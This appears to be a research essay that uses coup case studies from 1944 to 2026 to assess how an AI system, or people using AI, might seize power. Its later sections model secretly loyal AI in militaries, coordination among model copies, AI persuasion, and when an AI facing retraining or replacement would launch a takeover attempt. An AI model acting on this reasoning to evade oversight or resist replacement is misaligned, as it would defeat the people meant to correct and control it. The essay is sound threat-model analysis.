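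Much less force was enough in Dacca, the capital of Bangladesh, on 15 August 1975. Two majors, Faruque Rahman and Khandaker Abdur Rashid, led men from a tank regiment and an artillery regiment. Their soldiers killed President Sheikh Mujibur Rahman and most of his family at his lightly guarded private house. The tanks had no shells for their main guns. Mujib had a counterweight force, the Rakkhi Bahini, but its commander was abroad and its men did not fight.

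Another officer announced on the radio that Mujib was dead and that the army had taken power. The army as a whole had not decided to do so, yet the heads of the armed services declared their loyalty to a new president the same day. Unlike the report of the ruler's death in Berlin, the one in Dacca was true, so loyal officers had nobody to rescue.

Writers disagree about how isolated the majors were. Anthony Mascarenhas interviewed them for *Bangladesh: A Legacy of Blood* (1986), which treats the coup largely as their own work. Lawrence Lifschultz argued in *Bangladesh: The Unfinished Revolution* (1979) that the plotters had earlier contacts with American officials. Writers have also long disputed what General Ziaur Rahman, then deputy army chief, knew beforehand. If senior officers quietly consented, the majors held a much stronger position than their rank suggests, and their bluff with empty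 tanks explains less of the outcome.

The majors' success was brief. Other officers moved against them in November, and the majors left the country. The coup still counts as successful under the seven-day rule.

### Mali, March 2012

The coup that interrupted the radio experiment in rural Mali apparently began as a riot. On 21 March 2012 soldiers at Kati, a garrison town near the capital, Bamako, turned on the visiting defence minister over the army's poor equipment in its war against rebels in the north. By evening, soldiers had driven into the capital and were fighting at the palace and the state broadcaster. Early the next morning they announced on television that they had removed the government. Captain Amadou Sanogo, who had been almost unknown, became their leader.

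President Amadou Toumani Touré escaped with the help of loyal paratroopers. Matthews found that coups usually fail when the plotters don't capture the ruler, but Touré didn't rally the army from hiding, and he resigned in April. His final term was due to end within weeks, so officers who fought for him would have risked their lives to keep him in office only briefly. Some paratroopers attacked the junta at the end of April, but by then its men were in place and won.

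Accounts differ on whether anyone at Kati had thought of a coup before the riot. Some officers may have had a plan ready, but it probably wasn't a careful one, since the soldiers lost track of the president and had to choose a leader in a hurry. The minister's visit also gave them an opportunity that plotters could not have arranged.

The new rulers got much less than they wanted. Rebels overran the north within two weeks, and neighbouring states pressured the junta into accepting a civilian interim president, although Sanogo kept considerable influence.

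### Turkey, July 2016

The plotters in Turkey had fighter jets, tanks and helicopters, and they had prepared in detail. According to Turkish prosecutors, they meant to begin at 3 a.m. on 16 July but started the previous evening because they feared the intelligence service had discovered the plot. People were still awake, the streets were full and many were watching television.

This case is close to the test of planning described earlier, in which a leak forces plotters to act too soon. The result fits the view that preparation matters, although the government had also been alerted.

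The soldiers took the chief of the general staff hostage and made a newsreader on state television announce that the armed forces were in control. Within about half an hour, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on a private channel through a video call on a presenter's phone and asked people to go out into the streets. He had been on holiday and left his hotel before the team sent to seize him arrived.

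Erdoğan's call had at least three effects. Everyone watching learned that he was free, and knew that others had learned it too. Large crowds then made it harder for soldiers to hold their positions without shooting civilians, and showed undecided officers that many people would resist. The first effect didn't depend on public support for Erdoğan but the other two did, so the coordination model and the election model each explain part of the outcome.

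The plotters were also weaker than one would expect from their equipment. Turkey's general staff later counted 8,651 soldiers who had taken part, about 1.5% of the armed forces. The commander of the First Army in Istanbul publicly opposed them, which contradicted the claim that the armed forces had acted together.

The government blames followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who denied ordering the coup. Some analysts think officers with other motives joined in, and others suspect the authorities knew more in advance than they admitted. If the government was waiting for the plotters, Erdoğan's call did less to defeat them than it appeared to.

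### Madagascar, October 2025

In late 2025, soldiers deposed elected governments in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, according to ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command. In Madagascar, young protesters began a revolt on 25 September over water shortages and power cuts. On 11 October members of CAPSAT, an army personnel and administrative unit, urged other troops to disobey orders to shoot, joined the crowds in the capital, and then claimed command of the armed forces.

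President Andry Rajoelina left the country. On 14 October parliament voted to impeach him, and Colonel Michael Randrianirina of CAPSAT announced that the military was taking power. By then most of the people who could have resisted had seen soldiers change sides in public. This fits Casper and Tyson's model of protest as a public signal, although anger at the president could have moved the soldiers directly.

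CAPSAT had also helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, so its soldiers and everyone watching them had a precedent. It is unclear how far ahead Randrianirina planned, but the protests gave the soldiers an opportunity they had not created. He denied that the takeover was a coup, and the country's constitutional court invited him to govern, but the African Union treated the takeover as unconstitutional and suspended Madagascar.

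### Benin, December 2025

Two months later, soldiers in Benin announced a coup on television, but it failed the same day. Salifu (2025) reproduces the cabinet's account in *REVEALED*. At about 2 a.m. on 7 December, mutineers attacked the home of General Bertin Bada, head of President Patrice Talon's military cabinet. Bada escaped, but they fatally wounded his wife. They also tried to seize the army's chief of staff.

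In an interview summarised by Benin Web TV, Colonel Dieudonné Tévoédjrè, the commander of the Republican Guard, said he heard of the attacks at 2:10 a.m. and put his men on the highest alert. The opening attacks therefore gave the guard almost three hours' warning before the mutineers reached Talon's residence at about 5 a.m., and the guard beat them back after 45 minutes of heavy fighting.

The mutineers went to the television station only after this defeat. Eight of them appeared on screen and declared that Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri was in charge. *Benin* (Ford, 2025) describes Tigri as a former member of Talon's protection detail, so he probably knew something about the defences. Beverly Ochieng, a security analyst quoted in DW's *With Benin elections near, failed coup shakes democracy* (2025), thought the mutineers' list of grievances was meant to reach as many people as possible.

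Some people believed the broadcast, including a retired teacher quoted in AFP's *Benin president declares nation ‘under control’ after foiled coup* (2025), who said that seeing the statement repeated on a loop had convinced her that it was a real coup. But a source close to Talon was already telling journalists that the plotters "only control the television", and the interior minister soon appeared on the same channel to say that the attempt had failed. Army officers had better sources than the teacher and could learn that the president was safe and that his guard had won.

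In eNCA's *French special forces helped Benin after attempted coup*, Tévoédjrè puts the number of mutineers at about 100. They had armoured vehicles and were counting on surprise, but the wider army did not join them, and other units came to the guard's aid without being asked. The mutineers held the army's chief of staff for about a day, but, as in Turkey, this did not bring the senior officer's subordinates over to the plotters.

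Accounts differ on how much foreign help mattered. Obasi, in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*, gives Nigeria and the West African regional bloc ECOWAS much of the credit. Tévoédjrè says that French special forces helped only with mopping up after Benin's army had done the job. The order of events mostly supports him, because Nigerian aircraft struck at the end of the day, after the mutineers had lost at the residence and the television station and were surrounded in their base. However, most of this chronology comes from a government and a commander who had strong reasons to praise their own troops.

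Early press reports are not much more reliable. Ford wrote that General Bada had died, but AFP's corrected report, *'Several' deaths in thwarted Benin coup* (2025), lists his wife among the dead.

Benin also casts some doubt on the idea that Touré fell in Mali because his term was nearly over. Talon had only four months left in office, and his guard still fought hard for him. One difference is that Talon's chosen successor was the overwhelming favourite to replace him, so officers who backed Talon could expect the next president to reward them.

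### Niger, August 2026

General Abdourahamane Tiani, Niger's military ruler, commanded the presidential guard for 12 years before he took power in 2023. Since then the guard has had the best equipment and the safest postings, while regular units have lost many men fighting jihadists, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026). Soldiers from those regular units rose against him late on 28 August 2026.

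Residents of the capital, Niamey, heard gunfire from the airport around midnight and then near the palace (Associated Press, *Inside 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta, how Russian forces intervened*, 2026). The mutineers took Base 101, the air base at the airport, but the presidential guard repelled an attack on the palace. State television went off the air for just over an hour (Ehigiator, *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, 2026), but the mutineers did not use it.

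The mutineers never made any public statement, according to AFP's *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion* (2026). Tiani was silent too. For most of a day, officers elsewhere had little information beyond gunfire and rumours.

Yvan Guichaoua, a conflict researcher interviewed in allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026), says many people then waited to see what would happen. Nobody knew which side the Republican Guard would take, and there were rumours that army units might change sides. A European diplomat told Associated Press that the mutineers were trying to rally soldiers stationed outside the city. Singh would expect a credible announcement to matter most in these conditions. The mutineers didn't make one, so nobody can know whether it would have changed the outcome.

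Analysts disagree about which side was stronger. Guichaoua thinks the mutineers were clearly weaker, because the presidential guard was well equipped and the palace well defended. Wassim Nasr of the Soufan Centre, a New York think tank, told the Associated Press that the mutineers outnumbered the guardsmen sent to retake the base, and that it was unclear who was in control until the Russians stepped in. Both could be right, since a smaller force with armoured vehicles can hold a palace but be unable to recapture an airfield.

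Russia's Africa Corps, a paramilitary force, had only 200 to 300 people in Niger. allAfrica's *Des dizaines d'arrestations parmi les soldats mutinés, retour au calme à Niamey* (2026) reports that some mutineers surrendered after long talks and that the presidential guard attacked the rest with support from Russian drones. It calls the Russian role decisive. Nasr remarked that all-out repression is easier for a foreign force. The Russian troops had no comrades among the mutineers and little reason to wait to see which side Nigerien officers would take. Coordination affects the outcome less when one armed group will fight whatever the others do.

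The Africa Corps also had its headquarters in the same airport complex as the base the mutineers seized, which probably made it harder for the Russians to stay out. Algeria sent four fighter jets, but whether they affected the fighting is less clear. allAfrica's *Algeria Sends Fighter Jets to Niger After a Failed Military Coup* (2026) reports that they arrived after the uprising broke out, while the researcher Alex Thurston lists Algeria's air force among the loyalists' supporters.

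Nobody has established what the mutineers wanted. Guichaoua leans towards calling it a coup attempt, because they attacked the palace, the broadcaster and the airport. Another researcher told AFP that it was just an uprising within the army. Niger's government first called it an outburst by undisciplined soldiers. allAfrica's *Niger* (2026) reports that state television then broadcast a captain's claim, made without evidence, that France and several neighbouring countries had backed it.

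Even the order of events is uncertain. *Niger Retakes Military Base After Failed Coup Attempt* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says that the soldiers attacked the base first and then moved towards the palace and the broadcaster. In the French-language account, they went to the palace and the broadcaster first and then retreated to the base. Their silence is unsurprising if the events began as a protest at the base that grew, but it was a serious failure of planning if they set out to take the capital.

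### Which claims the cases rule out

The table sorts the main influences on each outcome. The entries under "Plan" are the least certain.

| Case | Position | Plan | Signal | Chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1944 | Staff officers able to issue orders to the home army | A year's work that depended on Hitler's death | Hitler was dead, until he telephoned | The bomb only wounded him | Failed |
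| Saigon, 1960 | Colonels with paratroopers in the capital | Took key sites but stopped to negotiate | Rebel broadcasts against Diem's own messages | No single accident stands out | Failed |
| Dacca, 1975 | Majors with tanks and artillery, perhaps with senior consent | Simple, with little to fall back on | Mujib was dead and the army in charge | The loyal militia's commander was abroad | Succeeded |
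| Mali, 2012 | Soldiers based near the capital | Apparently improvised | Television announcement, with little reply | The minister's visit set off a riot | Succeeded |
| Turkey, 2016 | A small part of the army, with senior commanders opposed | Detailed, but begun hours early | A newsreader's statement against the president's live call | The president left his hotel in time | Failed |
| Madagascar, 2025 | A unit in the capital, with crowds on its side | Little evidence of long preparation | Soldiers joined protesters in public | Protests created the opening | Succeeded |
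| Benin, 2025 | About 100 soldiers with armour against an alert guard | The first attacks warned the defenders | Television statement after a defeat | A general escaped | Failed |
| Niger, 2026 | Front-line units against a strong guard and Russian troops | Several targets, aims unclear | No public statement | Unclear | Failed |

Saigon is the best counterexample to the claim that signalling is enough. The rebels held the radio station, the army headquarters and the airport, and still lost. Benin and Turkey also count against it, but less strongly, because the announcements were poor and the governments answered quickly. A defender of Singh could say that none of these plotters made a fact, since officers had good reason to doubt them. But anyone who says this concedes a good deal, since officers had reason to doubt the messages mostly because the president was free and had troops who would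 fight.

Mali is the clearest evidence against the claim that a coup needs careful planning, and Madagascar is probably evidence against it too. Dacca is a weaker counterexample because the majors had thought about their coup for months. Berlin, the most elaborately prepared of the eight, is evidence against the separate claim that careful planning is enough.

Failed plotters made many mistakes that better preparation might have caught, but successful plotters made mistakes of a similar size. Among the failures, Olbricht's group had not agreed on what to do if Hitler survived, and the mutineers in Benin alerted the guard three hours before they reached it. Among the successes, Mali's soldiers let the president get away, and the majors in Dacca relied on tanks that couldn't fire their main guns. Historians pay less attention to the successful plotters' mistakes because nobody exploited them.

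In all five failures, armed men fought or moved against the plotters within about a day. In the three successes, the ruler's defenders did little or gave up early. This difference is partly a result of how each coup was going, since troops are more willing to defend a ruler who looks likely to survive. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Benin's guard fought before anyone knew who would win. A plan that was good enough against Touré's government in Mali would probably have failed against Talon's guard, so no single standard of planning separates the coups that succeeded from those that failed.

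## What the coup record implies for AI takeover

AI could change both the position from which an attempt to seize power starts and the resistance it meets, whether a few people use AI as a tool or an AI makes the attempt itself. That would also change how good the plan must be.

### How researchers on AI use coups

Researchers who write about AI mostly cite coups to show that a small group can take over a country. The fullest treatment is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It covers people using AI to seize power, not AI systems seizing it for themselves, and assumes AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and persuasion. Leaders could then replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could also build systems with secret loyalties, or a few people could keep the most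 capable systems to themselves.

Forethought adopts Singh's idea that coups often succeed by looking inevitable. It also cites De Bruin's examples of tiny forces that overthrew governments: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981. The Gabon and Ghana cases are weaker precedents than they look. French troops put Gabon's president back in office within days, so that coup would fail the seven-day test. The group in Ghana got little help until other soldiers heard that Rawlings was behind the coup.

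*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile's 1973 coup as a precedent for a sudden takeover by AI. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its vote to 44% six months earlier, but he could do little to stop the military from defecting. While acknowledging that humans carried out the whole coup, the paper suggests that an AI agent might one day orchestrate something similar through remote coordination. The coup shows how fast an elected government can fall, but the men who overthrew Allende already commanded the armed forces, and an AI working remotely would not.

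AI could also reduce the number of people a coup requires. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts traditional coups, which take many human conspirators, with AI-enabled ones that a small group could carry out. A smaller plot is easier to keep secret because any recruit might inform on the others. If each recruit has an independent 2% chance of giving the plot away, a plot with 50 recruits has a 36% chance of staying secret, while a plot with five has a 90% chance.

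Nobody seems to have used coup success rates to work out how good an AI's plan to seize power would have to be, so the arguments on each side have to come from published claims made for other purposes.

### Two arguments

The argument from ordinary plans runs as follows:

1. People have often seized power in coups with ordinary or even careless plans.
2. A capable AI system, or a person using one, could plan at least as well as they did.
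3. A takeover therefore doesn't require a near-optimal plan, and the difficulty of computing one offers little protection.

The argument from position reaches a more reassuring conclusion:

1. Most people who seized power in coups already had rank, troops or high office, and they inherited a state that kept working.
2. They won largely because other people expected them to win. Once a plotter has created that expectation, extra cleverness adds little.
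3. An AI system starts without rank, troops or office.
4. The coup record is therefore weak evidence that an AI could take over, and greater intelligence would only partly make up for its weaker position.

A reader can accept most of both arguments. The argument from ordinary plans holds only for attackers placed roughly as well as coup plotters were. The argument from position assumes that AI systems will stay outside the institutions that matter, but companies and governments may well bring them in. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how an AI, or someone using it, could get into a position like a general's.

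### Attackers who start inside

People who use AI to seize power may already hold the kind of position that coup plotters rely on. Forethought thinks the most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects. People in the first two groups already carry out coups, so the need for such a position gives little reassurance about them.

A head of state is better placed than almost any ordinary plotter. In his August 2025 interview on AXRP, Davidson says mature democracies have held up well against military coups but look less secure against "executive coups", his term for self-coups. For such cases, Zhu's figure of a 79% success rate among leaders who tried to outstay their terms may be a better starting point than the usual 50%. It is only a rough guide, because many of those leaders faced weak courts and parliaments, and leaders who expected to fail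 probably never tried.

In Davidson's clearest example, planning hardly matters. The United States hurries to put military robots into service during a period of tension with China, and the president insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. Once they do, he can ignore the other branches of government. He needs no brilliant AI adviser because, as Davidson puts it, "the strategy was just quite obvious". The example supports the claim that a takeover doesn't need a near-optimal plan, but it does so because the president's position is so strong, which is the central factor in the argument from position. The hard part would be overcoming objections from officials and the public to making the robots loyal to him, and that might take considerable political skill.

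An AI system acting on its own behalf would need someone to give it a position. This could happen gradually, as institutions hand over more of their work. A system that drafts orders or manages supplies for an army has some of an insider's knowledge and access, but not a general's authority over other officers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests a faster route, in which a rogue AI persuades a dictator to help it in return for technological or political advantages. The AI would then rely on the dictator's position and share the dictator's weaknesses, including generals who might object to the arrangement.

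### Outsiders who found allies

Some outsiders have taken over empires. Daniel Kokotajlo's post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* argues that a small force can do this with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. When he attacked the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. He had made up for his lack of position within the empire by recruiting people who resented Aztec rule.

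Readers objected that European diseases accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then dropped that limit after reading three long histories. His best reply is the case of Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without help from any plague. But Afonso had good ships and more support from home, and he aimed to hold ports rather than rule empires.

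These cases weaken the claim that only insiders can seize power, but they give less support to the idea that outsiders can do it with ordinary plans. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, credits the conquistadors' success partly to unusually good strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks they learned from earlier conquests. Three famous victories also can't show how often outsiders succeed, although he argues that there were few failures.

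### Dependence on other people

New rulers need people to keep collecting taxes, running power stations and obeying orders. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back. He expects powerful AI to weaken this check, because a ruler could use it to replace people who refuse to cooperate. Forethought adds that strikes and civil disobedience might then stop working, and that a ruler could replace even loyal supporters.

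The coup record is most informative about the period when an AI would still need human labor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a rogue AI would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware. An AI that took over during this period would have to keep millions of people working, and it would face much the same problem as a junta. If robots and AI systems could run an economy and an army by themselves, human fence-sitters would matter much less, and so would most of what Singh and others have learned about them.

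AI might also help people coordinate before then. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that AI will help non-state armed groups communicate securely and find partners. It predicts more attacks but says a higher success rate is unlikely, because coordination depends on sustained relationships that AI cannot yet replace. This is a forecast rather than an experimental result, but it is consistent with the advantage that coup plotters gain from having served with their colleagues for years.

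### When the fence-sitters are AI systems

If armies replace soldiers with AI systems, those systems will become the undecided units. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested to Davidson that a coup would be hard to start if the systems were as diverse as people. Davidson replied that 10% of the systems could be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

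This resembles his example of a tenth of a human army, but the other 90% are passive for a different reason. Human officers hold back because they are unsure what their colleagues will do, while AI systems might hold back because their designers told them to stay out of political disputes. In Accra in 1967 and Benin in 2025, relatively small numbers of loyal soldiers defeated the plotters while many others waited. If designers made every neutral system stand aside, nobody would be left to defeat the plotters.

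Telling AI systems to resist coups is also risky, because a system might mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one or believe a false report of a coup. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear what AI systems should do when authorities disagree about what is legal.

It recommends that armies use AI from several independent providers, so that no single developer can secretly control all of their systems. How much this helps depends on what the uncompromised systems do. Suppose that each provider supplies an equal share of an army's AI systems, and that each provider's systems have an independent 30% chance of joining a given plotter. The table shows the plotter's chance of success.

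| Number of suppliers | If the coup needs most suppliers' systems | If one supplier's systems are enough because the rest stand aside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 66% |
| 5 | 16% | 83% |

Using more suppliers makes the army safer if the loyal systems resist, but more vulnerable if they do nothing. These numbers are invented, and real suppliers' systems would not be fully independent, since they might share training methods or components. Still, Davidson's claim about the passive 90% suggests that rules on whether loyal systems should resist may matter as much as the number of suppliers.

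AI systems may also coordinate in ways that officers can't. A thousand copies of one model have the same training and may respond to the same situation in the same way, so they might act together without any broadcast. In the officers' game, they would be closer to one player than to a thousand. Plotters wouldn't need to convince each copy that the others would join, but if they had misjudged the model, all the copies would refuse. The argument that AI systems would coordinate well against people relies heavily on this similarity, so it is weaker for systems from different developers, which might have different goals and would have to strike a bargain.

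Human officers could become easier to coordinate too. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers consult the same AI adviser, and plotters who control it use it to tell everyone that a coup already has broad support. Private advice to each officer would not normally create common knowledge, but it might if every officer knew that the others were consulting the same system.

### How persuasive AI is

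The argument from position assumes that intelligence gives only a limited advantage in persuading people. Recent experiments give some reason to doubt this, although *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, but results depended strongly on the setting and on how researchers used the AI.

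Later results have been more favourable to AI. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), conversations with chatbots changed people's political views by 0.203 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.135 for a short video of a human advocate. The comparison is slightly unfair to humans, because a chatbot, unlike a video, can answer objections.

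Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave humans a much better chance in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In one experiment, AI systems competed with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

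The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. But when they made the AI write at human speed, in messages of about 50 words instead of nearly 300, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information faster, not by understanding people better.

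This kind of advantage may not help much in the first hours of a coup. An officer deciding whether to resist has little time to read and wants to know what other commanders are doing. A long, well-informed message can't show that they have joined the coup. Nor can an AI easily send the signal Singh describes, in which a general risks his own life by appearing on television. Even if a conversation changes one officer's opinion, that officer still doesn't know what the others think.

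Before a coup, the advantage could be more useful, because recruitment or propaganda may take months and an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once. Some evidence also suggests that AI persuasion affects behaviour as well as opinions. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity. But nobody in these experiments risked prison, and giving to charity is far easier than joining an illegal plot.

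The size of the effect would matter most in a close contest, where a few officers can decide the outcome. A 4.6-point lead in a policy discussion doesn't show how many officers an AI could win over, but even a modest advantage might change some outcomes without the AI being able to persuade everyone of everything.

### What better strategy would add

An AI could also use its intelligence to plan. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that intelligence has diminishing returns in long-term strategy, because the world is too chaotic for elaborate plans to work. They think that beyond some point in the future, even a sophisticated planner can't predict events better than a simple rule of thumb.

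They cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests as partial support. Men who later ran large companies averaged 6.7, below the 7.4 of those who became doctors, but earned about three times as much. This suggests that high intelligence is not the main requirement for leadership. But the scores cover a fairly narrow human range, so they are weak evidence about an AI that might be far outside it.

If Barak and Edelman are right, a brilliant plan would give an AI little advantage over a simple one. That weakens the fear of an unbeatable strategist, but it also supports the argument that an ordinary plan could be enough, since the difficulty of computing the best plan would not protect anyone.

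They think defenders' own use of AI offers better protection. They imagine a contest between an AI with long-term goals and people who have powerful AI tools for specific tasks. In a coup, such tools might help a government detect a false announcement or quickly prove that the president is free. Forethought agrees that groups with similar capabilities could keep each other in check, but worries that only a few people will have the best systems. The outcome may then depend more on how widely people share AI than on how intelligent it becomes.

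Davidson expects AI to become good at persuasion before it becomes good at political strategy. Training data contain plenty of conversations that show what persuades people, but a political plan may take years to succeed or fail, and its results are hard to interpret. If he is right, AI systems might gain important positions while they are still ordinary strategists, and the record of how ordinary plans have fared would then be quite relevant to them.

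### One country for a week or the world for good

Warnings about AI takeover usually concern something much larger and more lasting than holding one country for a week, and that could require a very good plan after all. Suppose an AI had to take control of several countries separately, with an equal and independent chance of success in each.

| Chance in each country | Chance in all of 5 countries | Chance in all of 10 countries |
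|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

A takeover that proceeds country by country is like the plan in which every part has to work. Plotters with the usual coup success rate in each country would almost certainly fail overall, and raising the chance in each country from 90% to 99% would still make a large difference. The argument from ordinary plans is therefore much weaker for this kind of takeover.

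This objection might not hold, for two reasons. First, if many countries relied on the same AI systems, success in one might make success in the others more likely. Second, seizing power in one country might be enough. Forethought suggests that rapid progress in AI could make the leading country so dominant that whoever seized it could effectively control the rest of the world. But this depends on a large lead, which other governments, some of them with nuclear weapons, would have strong reasons to prevent.

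AI could also make it easier to hold on to power. Forethought argues that a leader with a loyal AI workforce would no longer depend on allies who might desert, and might stay in power indefinitely. But Davidson points out that if the AI only seemed loyal and its real goals were different, it might eventually replace the leader. The leader could therefore still have an unreliable ally, and would have far fewer people to turn to for help.

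### When an AI would act

Even an AI that planned as well as human plotters might have a very different success rate, because it might require different odds before acting. Human plotters weigh the rewards of office against the risk of prison or execution, and it is unclear what the equivalents would be for an AI. It might lose little if developers shut down one copy and left others running, but it might lose everything if they responded to the attempt by retraining all the copies.

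The value of waiting could also be different. Let p be an AI's chance of success now and p′ its chance if it waits, and let q be the risk that people discover or replace it in the meantime. As before, V is the gain from success and L the loss from failure, and discovery or replacement is as bad for the AI as a failed attempt. Acting now is worth p(V + L) − L on average. Waiting and then acting is worth (1 − q)p′(V + L) − L. As long as the later attempt would be worth making, the AI does better by acting now only if

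p > (1 − q)p′.

The AI's choice between acting now and waiting depends only on how its chances of success would change and how risky waiting is, not on how much it stands to gain or lose.

| What the AI expects if it waits | Later chance of success | Risk while waiting | Chance it needs to act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing responsibilities and little scrutiny | 95% | 5% | 90% |
| Growing responsibilities and close scrutiny | 95% | 40% | 57% |
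| Almost certain replacement by a newer model | 95% | 90% | 10% |

The AI in the first row would rarely make a failed attempt, so people might get no warning from earlier failures. Most attempts by the AI in the last row would fail. Capozza explains the steady success rate of coups by the risks and rewards that human plotters face. If that is right, there is no reason to expect the same rate from AI. An observer who saw only an AI's success rate could overestimate how well a patient AI plans and underestimate how well a desperate one does.

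The example assumes that the AI estimates its chances accurately. An overconfident AI would act too early, as overconfident officers do, and its failures might give people time to respond. In this model, close scrutiny makes discovery more likely, but it can also lead an AI to act sooner and at worse odds.

People who use AI to seize power also have launch thresholds. Forethought hopes that many of them would be opportunists who would consider a coup only if they found themselves with a clear chance of success. Safeguards could then deter them by keeping that chance below their threshold. This would reduce the number of attempts rather than the success rate, so a government that judged its safeguards by the share of attempts they defeated could wrongly conclude that they were useless.
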